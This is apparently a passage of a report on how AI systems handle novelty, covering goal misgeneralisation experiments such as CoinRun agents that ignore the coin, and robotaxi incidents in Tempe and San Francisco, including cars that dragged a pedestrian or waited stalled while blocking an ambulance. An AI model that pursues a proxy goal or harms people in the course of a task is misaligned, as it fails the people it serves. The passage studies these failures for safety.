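Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. The conditions are sufficient because each street reveals whether it rained, so the streets share this information. In Bob's model, all the information they share passes through Bob's variables, so those variables must include whether it rained.

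The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use the wetness of either street as his hidden variable, since either one trivially explains the connection. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each street on its own must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also allows for small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

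This is some reason for optimism about de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent. In a gas at equilibrium, any fairly large chunk gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and chunks that are far apart are otherwise nearly independent, so temperature is approximately a natural latent. A quantum model that makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains the connection between them must contain the temperature in some form, even if it has no classical atoms.

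The theorem doesn't help the delivery robot. Before the household robots arrived, a photograph at the door and a customer's confirmation each showed that a delivery had succeeded, so "delivered" was close to a natural latent over those two observations. Now customers confirm parcels that never appear in a photograph, and redundancy fails. The theorem helps when a system gets a better model of the same world and the old model was right about the relevant observations. It can't preserve a concept that depended on a pattern that no longer exists.

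Natural latents don't always exist, and when they do, someone still has to find them in the new model. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, an earlier post on natural latents, suggests searching data for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. This could find concepts that different models are likely to share, but it wouldn't show which of those concepts people value.

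### Agents that ran past the coin

A system can learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training, a problem called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. An agent with this problem earns little reward in a new environment even though it acts competently, apparently because it is pursuing a different goal, whereas an agent with a *capability* failure does nothing sensible there.

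Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges monsters and pits to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent of this kind has an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to these values. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

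In another game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of a level could find them anywhere in the level. A little variation of the right kind is enough once researchers know which proxy they need to separate from the intended goal.

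Adapting well to a new environment does not protect a system against this failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased model of what is rewarding, improving its model of how the world works makes it pursue the wrong goal more competently. HYDRA's repairs, for instance, improved only its model of how the world works.

### When the signs disagree

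In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. This was a mistake if the designers cared about lines, but nothing in the training showed whether they cared about shape or colour.

Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for cases where conditions change so much that definitions and concepts stop being valid. A goal has splintered when several natural readings of it agree on every old case but disagree on a new one. *Concept extrapolation* is the attempt to extend a splintered concept safely to the new cases.

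*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested an algorithm for this on the coin game. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, recording images but receiving no reward. The algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at one image for each candidate and picked the correct goal. The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

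| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50 |
| Ordinary training | 59.13 |
| Prudent | 65.42 |
| Goal picked by a person | 71.70 |

The first two rows show that an agent can collect many coins without aiming for them. The last agent, which needed only one choice from a person, did aim for them and even turned back for a coin it had passed.

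The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is still an overstatement. The agent was tested on one game and missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check it. The agent also had to explore the changed levels before it could find the ambiguity, and that kind of exploration may not be safe in a real setting such as a street.

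The prudent strategy works in CoinRun because an agent can collect the coin and then run to the end. But a parcel can't be both at the customer's door and in the basement, so an agent that averages those two readings of "delivered" could leave it on the stairs, which satisfies neither.

### Can training separate a goal from its proxy?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why ordinary training so easily produces a system that pursues a proxy for the intended goal. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 mazes out of 100. A mouse that always runs to that corner has an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may well produce this mouse.

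They therefore apply worst-case training to regret, the shortfall from the best possible score. An adversary looks for mazes in which the current policy has high regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these are the mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so the mouse trains on more of them. They prove that a policy close to the best by this measure will also do nearly as well as possible on the true goal, for any shift within the set of mazes the designers specified.

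In experiments on three tasks, ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two until the right and wrong goals called for different behaviour in about 10 per cent of levels. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough. The regret-based methods mostly needed fewer such levels. The most advanced one avoided the wrong goal in all three tasks at every share above zero that the researchers tested, down to one level in 100,000. But it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level, which is seldom possible in real tasks. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than ordinary training on a version of the keys-and-chests game.

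One variant made random edits to the levels, and could prevent the failure even if no original level separated the cheese from the corner. This meant nobody had to think of each such level individually, but someone still had to write an editor that could produce them and a reward that was correct in them. An editor for the delivery robot might move doors around, but it wouldn't introduce household robots. Even if it did, the delivery robot would still earn its reward for the photograph.

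Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether anyone can predict which goal an agent will pursue in a new environment. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes, with one target for some agents and two in turn for others. Then they gave the agents 276 pairs of objects to choose from, including some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

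Training had rewarded the agents only for reaching particular objects, but it left them with fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never seen. The researchers used each agent's choices in some pairs of objects to give every object a score for that agent. In 89.73 per cent of the other pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent preferred colour, so an engineer can't assume that a preference found in one set-up will hold in another. Brown and Young predict preferences better by modelling the whole training history. They treat an agent's preferences as a few hidden quantities that each stage of training pushes towards higher reward. Their predictions are accurate even for kinds of training history that the method was not fitted to.

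Training history matters because early goals persist. Agents trained to seek one object and then another still valued features of the first, even when those features were irrelevant to the second task. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features. Swapping the order of the two stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences. These agents were small networks in toy mazes, but if larger systems behave similarly, developers who correct a goal with further training may leave part of the old goal in place.

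## What has happened when physical machines met situations nobody planned for?

An agent that runs past the coin in a simulated maze loses some reward and starts the next level, but a physical machine can't undo a collision. It also has less time to adapt. HYDRA needed at least six more games to recover after its cart became heavier, while a car travelling at 40 miles an hour (mph) covers 18 metres every second and may have only two seconds to respond to something new.

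A physical machine also has no action that is always safe. A computer program that can't continue can usually print an error message and wait without doing much harm. But a car that stops may block an ambulance, and a car that moves out of the way may run over someone. The cars in a fleet also usually run the same software, so an assumption that fails in one can fail in all of them at the same time, whereas human drivers seldom all make the same mistake at once.

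Much of the evidence comes from robotaxis and their test cars, because US regulators require companies to report crashes and, in California, long stoppages. Three cases have detailed records. In each, the designers may have faced an event nobody could have foreseen, failed to plan for one they could have foreseen, or foreseen the event but misjudged its scale.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

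On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

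The software classed each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. It assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that someone would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept classing them as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their movement.

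Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. The woman's class changed again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
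| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane, directly in its path |

The sensors first detected the pedestrian when the car was roughly 110 metres from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, it could have stopped in about 40 metres, even under its own limits on braking. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It could classify unfamiliar things as "other", but this was little help because it assumed that such things don't move.

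The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding the pedestrian now required harder braking than the design allowed, so the software began a one-second pause in braking called *action suppression*. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator a chance to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake hard unnecessarily.

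When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds remained. The design allowed maximum braking only if it would prevent a collision, and by then braking could not. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had started braking with 1.2 seconds remaining, using the permitted maximum and the faster build-up that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

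The operator had been looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber also kept the Volvo's built-in emergency braking off while its own system was driving, and had cut the operators in each car from two to one some months earlier.

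Pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk are easy to foresee. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for them, and the operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely. In Dietterich's terms, these pedestrians were in the designers' known universe but only partly in the modelled one. Uber relied on the operator to handle the danger but barely monitored the operator's attention.

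After the crash, Uber changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and brake as hard as possible even when that would only make a crash less severe. Uber also removed action suppression, left the Volvo's own emergency braking on, brought back a second operator, and lowered the top test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

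In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. This shows that Uber had repaired the failure it knew about, but it's weak evidence about how the software would handle anything else the designers had left out. One of the repairs, the new goal, helps only with people who cross mid-road. Keeping an object's tracking history and braking to soften a crash should also help with things the engineers didn't anticipate.

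### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. It stopped, then drove on with her underneath. A report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and later published includes an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged its separate timelines into one:

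| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead against the signal |
| −4.8 | Predicted paths for her and a human-driven Nissan in the next lane are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane when the car is about 6.5 metres from the point of impact. This is the last moment at which braking could prevent contact |
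| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | A wheel slips against her legs, which triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres |

After a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it out of traffic, depending on the kind of collision. The car's body partly hid the woman from its laser sensors, and the software miscalculated her position. It therefore mistook a frontal impact for a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

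Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. Remote staff connected within five seconds and saw the car already pulling over, too late to stop it. Without the slipping wheel, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known they had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

Changing classifications contributed to the crash in Tempe, and the Cruise software also classified this pedestrian only intermittently. According to Exponent, however, this did not affect its decision to pull over, because after a collision the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. Cruise had built in the caution about unfamiliar objects that Uber's software lacked, but it wrongly assumed that the software had the object's correct location.

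Pulling over is usually sensible. Its goal is a stopped state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*, but Koopman points out that this doesn't guarantee the lowest risk. He also suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis that had become stranded in traffic may have encouraged a design that moved off so quickly.

Whether anyone could have foreseen this event depends on how narrowly you describe it. Few engineers would have thought to test the exact sequence. Cruise employees used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through this kind of impact, and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case". But even without imagining the Nissan's role, the designers could have foreseen that a person might be under the car after a collision. They didn't require the software to rule this out before moving.

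The first impact is harder to judge. Exponent found that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided it. Koopman replies that the danger had been building for several seconds. The car had more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived.

The next day, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet. Two senior executives decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. But Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving software and estimates that all of them had the defect. The report adds that the car would have stayed where it was if it had had an updated collision detector.

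California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, after the company failed to explain the dragging clearly to regulators. Cruise never returned to driverless service at its former scale. *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, records that the company had ceased operations.

### San Francisco, 2025: a fleet waiting for an answer

Two years after the Cruise car moved when it should have stayed still, cars in the same city from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, failed to move when they should have.

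On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals, and its cars have long been able to treat them as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns. In some cases, though, a car also sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

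Filings to the state regulator from Waymo (2026) and from the city, in the SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), give the following sequence:

- Around noon, the first signals go dark. Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems.
- At 2:20 pm, firefighters reach the electricity substation where the power cut began. A Waymo car is blocking traffic, and they have to spend time moving it.
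- At about 5:00 pm, requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and cars wait longer for answers.
- At 5:14 pm, dispatchers send out an ambulance. A stationary Waymo car blocks its route, and it arrives 40 minutes late.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the return of its cars.
- Between 6:00 and 8:00 pm, the city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis.

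Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, although not all were at dark traffic signals. More than 96 per cent of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The cars also drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the rule for dark signals mostly worked.

The delay came from a queue. To take invented numbers, suppose 20 remote employees can each answer one request a minute. If the cars send 18 requests a minute, most get an answer quickly. If they send 25, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes. A procedure that works in a small power cut can therefore fail abruptly in a larger one. The stationary cars also hold up traffic, including other robotaxis.

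The hotline for emergency services failed in a similar way. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, emergency calls from the public were about 40 per cent above average.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction helps identify what to repair, but it is less clear to the crew of a blocked ambulance. The software and the remote staff formed one system, and the software's cautious behavior was safe only while the staff could keep up.

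Waymo described the circumstances as a novel challenge. It had planned for dark traffic signals, uncertainty at junctions and remote help, but not for an event on this scale, with hundreds of cars needing the same help at once. There had also been an earlier warning about the hotline. According to the SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes during an emergency on 8 June 2025 without getting an effective response.

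Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes the company's director of product management as saying that in a regional power cut, cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The company also told city supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, and that its representative couldn't say how many people it had added to handle surges.

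### When the whole fleet has the same weakness

Averages can hide this kind of failure. Suppose each of 800 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting stuck in any given hour. If they get stuck independently, the average is 0.8 cars an hour, and the chance of ten or more getting stuck in the same hour is about one in 70 million. Now suppose cars never get stuck individually, but in one hour out of a thousand something stops all 800. The average is still 0.8 cars an hour, but the whole fleet stops about once every six weeks.

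The San Francisco power cut fell between these extremes. The cars shared a trigger, a rule for responding to it and a limited supply of remote staff. They may also have all depended on the phone network, which the power cut disrupted too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). None of these links matters much when only one car has a problem, so months of normal service would not have revealed how serious they were.

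A jammed fleet is also harder to clear than the same number of separate breakdowns. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law, some robotaxis blocked others during the power cut. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

Waymo's new fleet-wide message reduces one shared weakness but could create another, because it could spread an error through the fleet as quickly as a correction. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the power cut. If a message made every car in the area more decisive, and the software misread an officer's signals, many cars could make the same mistake at once. Nothing suggests that this has happened.

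The city is more worried about an earthquake, which could damage roads, start fires and knock out phone networks while causing far more emergency calls. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake. San Francisco wants operators to write emergency plans that scale with their fleets and to rehearse them with the city.

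### Incidents in 2026

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, KQED reports. The next day, San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on the power cut. The city's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" warnings directly into its software, which would keep cars out of emergency zones. Waymo's representative said he couldn't commit to that at the hearing.

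On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED. A California law had required operators of driverless cars to set up, by 1 July, a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds, which helps people report a jam but doesn't prevent one.

The fireworks case looks like another event that was foreseen, but on a smaller scale. The date is the same every year, the crowds are predictable, and a single robotaxi in that car park would have been a minor nuisance. This judgment is tentative because news reports establish that the cars were in the way, but not which rule or prediction put them there. The Austin case is even harder to classify. Ambulances are an ordinary part of traffic, so the encounter was foreseeable, but the car may have stopped for any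 of several reasons.

San Francisco's mayor, who has championed robotaxis, responded by calling on regulators and companies to adapt. He said the challenge now is whether the cars can work reliably in extraordinary conditions as well as normal ones.

### Are the cars still safer than human drivers?

Waymo says that its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco, KQED reports. Serious crashes are rare enough that establishing a reliable rate takes a great deal of driving. But a difference that large would matter far more to most road users than an occasional traffic jam, and nothing in the power-cut case contradicts Waymo's figure.

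A crash rate averages over all conditions, and most of the data comes from ordinary days. It also counts only crashes, so an ambulance delayed 40 minutes by a stationary robotaxi doesn't affect it, even if the patient dies. A fleet with an excellent crash rate could therefore still make a disaster worse.

Cruise's executives used the company's overall record to justify keeping its cars on the road. By the company's count, the October crash was the first in more than five million miles to injure a pedestrian. That record was relevant to how often the cars hit people, but it was little evidence of what a car would do with a person underneath it, because that had almost never happened.

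The number of collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians is uncertain. NHTSA later listed five, three of them with injuries, but its figures may cover a different period or different cars.

Case reports have the opposite weakness. They describe failures in detail but don't show how common those failures are, and investigators rarely write reports on cars that handled a strange situation without trouble. A complete comparison would also include human drivers, who caused congestion during the power cut too. The Cruise case began when a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled.

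In all three main cases, the designers could have foreseen the problem, at least in general terms, but this judgment also relies on hindsight. An investigation that works backwards from a crash will nearly always find an assumption that somebody could have questioned. Before the crash, the engineers faced thousands of such assumptions and didn't know which one would fail. The cases therefore show that companies overlook foreseeable events, but they can't show that better foresight would have caught most of them.

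Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to disclose. Exponent's analysis has many redacted passages, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports Cruise commissioned present the company as favourably as possible. City records also have gaps, because dispatchers and firefighters were busy with the emergency. The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many more.

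Waymo has published the number of long stops but treats their locations and durations as confidential. The SFMTA wants both so that, before the next emergency, it can check whether cars tend to get stuck near fire stations, hospitals or transit lines.

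## How much testing would show that dangerous surprises are rare?

A clean driving record doesn't show which surprises are still to come, but it does limit how frequent they can be. Suppose a delivery robot has the same small chance *r* of seriously injuring someone in every mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. Its chance of completing *n* miles without an injury is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

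e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = (ln 20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were above 3/*n* injuries per mile, the robot would complete *n* miles without an injury less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. After 30,000 miles without an injury, the bound is one injury per 10,000 miles. The robot may be much safer than that, but showing it would take more injury-free miles.

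Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and 3/*n* falls to that rate when *n* is about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred self-driving test cars running day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate that low to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths along the way. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

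A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, questioned the assumption of only 100 cars, pointing out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet that large would already be in public use, so other road users would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected.

### Has anyone driven far enough?

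Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about 51 million more than its count three months earlier. The total had passed 300 million by late October, according to Fraga (2026) in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*. One company has therefore covered the minimum distance that Kalra and Paddock gave in their RAND report ten years earlier.

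The requirement is 275 million miles only if nobody dies. It rises to about 435 million with one death and about 580 million with two. Waymo's headline figures group deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show which requirement applies. They imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. That is strong evidence that the cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the streets where they work, but the comparison covers all serious crashes, few of which are fatal.

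The software also changes, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). If only Waymo's last three months counted, 51 million miles without a death would still allow a death rate more than five times the human one. Tesla has fewer miles. It announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had driven 10 million, though Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that some of these may have been supervised. Even if none were, and nobody died, the death rate could still be up to about 27 times the human one.

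The formula also assumes that the miles are independent, which is reasonable for a child running into the road but wrong for an event that affects a whole city. If 800 robotaxis drive through one afternoon without an earthquake, they provide only one afternoon's evidence about earthquakes, however many miles they cover. A fleet that has spent two years in each of five cities has ten city-years of experience. If it has met no major earthquake, the upper bound on their rate is 3/10 a year in each city, or about one every three years, which is too high to be reassuring.

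### Kinds of event nobody has logged yet

The mileage bound deals with one kind of event at a time. The *Good–Turing estimate* instead gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind that isn't in the records. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking.

Suppose the delivery firm has logged 10,000 events in which a robot had to depart from its routine, and has sorted them into types, such as a fallen bicycle, a dog on a long lead or a wedding party. Three hundred of the types have occurred exactly once. Now delete one event at random and pretend that it is the next one to happen. It is new to the remaining log only if its type occurred once, and that is true of 300 events in 10,000. So:

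chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen once / events logged = 300/10,000 = 3 per cent

If the robots log 100 events a day, the engineers should expect about three new types tomorrow. By the mileage bound, a single type that has never appeared in 10,000 events probably makes up less than 3 in 10,000 of them, so the 3 per cent of events that are new are probably spread over a hundred or more unseen types, which neither estimate can identify.

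The estimate has weaknesses even in a stable world. It reflects how often events happen but ignores how much harm they do, so the 3 per cent might consist of harmless events, such as encounters with unusual garden gates, or of events in which the robot would run somebody over. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort events into types. If they split "dog on a lead" by breed, more types will have been seen only once, and the estimate will rise although the street is the same. If the robot does the sorting, it will classify the Onewheel rider as a pedestrian, and the log won't record a new type.

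### Tomorrow has to resemble the log

Deleting a random event and treating it as the next one makes sense only if the next event could just as well have been any of those in the log. The mileage bound needs the same assumption, that the rate *r* stays constant. Both calculations allow only for surprises that were possible all along but had not occurred.

This estimate no longer holds after an ontological shift. Before the apartment block bought its household robots, none of the 10,000 events could have involved handing a parcel to one. The week they arrive, half the deliveries to that building may do so. The 3 per cent estimate was sound before the change but doesn't apply afterwards. The changed give-way rule is worse, because it adds no new type of event to the log. An engineer can recalculate the estimate every week and treat a sudden rise as a sign that the world has changed, but the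 rise comes after the delivery robots have encountered the change.

Sometimes the company itself changes the conditions its system faces. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, but its published comparisons with human drivers cover only surface streets. A year later, after some of its cars had driven into a closed construction area, the state took them off the freeways. Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles, most of them presumably on city streets, provided little evidence about how its cars would handle freeway roadworks.

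### A heavy tail of surprises

Even if the environment doesn't change, testing may not find the dangerous surprises one by one. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk to a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The last row of the table applies the Good–Turing estimate to Koopman's figures.

| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
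|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one given type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| What a billion test miles reveal | Every type, about ten times each | About 1 per cent of the types |
| Miles between surprises after fixing all those seen | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new type | Near zero | About 99 per cent |

In the world with 100,000 types, the engineers fix about a thousand separate problems and make the car only 1 per cent better. Statisticians say such a world has a *heavy tail*, meaning that each rare event adds little risk but together they make up much of it. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that repeatedly driving the car and fixing what fails may never make it acceptably safe in such a world. Both worlds have the same number of surprises per mile, but the engineers can tell them apart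 from the log, because nearly every surprise in the heavy-tailed world is the first of its kind.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum essay, argues that cars face a heavy tail of rare situations because the real world has so many features that can vary, and the number of rare combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives an example made entirely of familiar parts. A person rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any decent training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but that isn't enough for the car to learn to tell these two situations apart.

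Koopman's calculation optimistically assumed that every fix works, which he now doubts. If a network trained to drive end to end has learned a bad behavior, finding the training data that will remove it can take a lot of work.

### Can many surprises share one response?

The forum essay's claim that patching one rare problem won't fix the others seems too strong, because a car can stop for an object in its lane without identifying it as a sofa, a lion or a tumbleweed. If one general rule handled 90 per cent of the types in Koopman's heavy-tailed world, the distance between unhandled surprises would rise from one million miles to ten million, whereas fixing individual problems for a billion miles increased it by 1 per cent.

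Testing is also much better at measuring how well a general rule works than at finding every type of surprise. The thousand surprises from a billion miles cover a tiny share of the types, but they are a fair sample of what happens on the road. If engineers choose a rule beforehand and it handles 900 of them, it should handle about 90 per cent of future surprises, give or take two percentage points. This holds however heavy the tail is, again provided that the environment stays the same.

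Koopman's own candidate for a shared response is remote assistance, which he calls "the unlikely hero". Four things have to go right:

- the car must realise that it needs help, although learned systems tend to be overconfident in just these situations;
- the assistant must understand the scene, which may include something that happened before the call, such as a person falling under the car;
- the assistant must have enough time and enough control over the car to fix the problem;
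- the assistant must not make a mistake that the car can't catch.

If each of the four steps went right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would go right 81 per cent of the time. These percentages are invented, but because the probabilities multiply, a single response meant to cover every situation covers fewer of them on the road. The response can also fail for many cars at once, as happened in San Francisco when hundreds of cars needed the same few people.

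### What safety engineers do about unknown hazards

Engineers first limit the conditions the vehicle will face by stating an *operational design domain*, the roads, weather and speeds in which it is designed to work. Dietterich describes the usual next steps, which are to list the known hazards, put a margin of safety around each, and find the best policy that respects the margins. A car that never drives in snow avoids any surprises caused by snow. But designers define the domain using concepts they already have, so it may not exclude changes they didn't anticipate. Conditions during the power cut, for example, still fit the domain "San Francisco, below 45 mph, no snow."

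ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers harm that vehicles cause when no part has broken but the design can't cope with the situation. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. The entries here are for the delivery robot.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A cloudburst hides the kerb | Light rain |
| Unknown | A Onewheel rider arrives faster than any pedestrian | The post office changes the shape of its boxes |

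Engineers reduce known hazards by redesigning the system or narrowing its domain, and look for unknown ones with varied road tests, simulation and analysis. They stop when they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can count the unknown hazardous scenarios, so that argument has to rest on estimates like those above, which depend on the same assumption.

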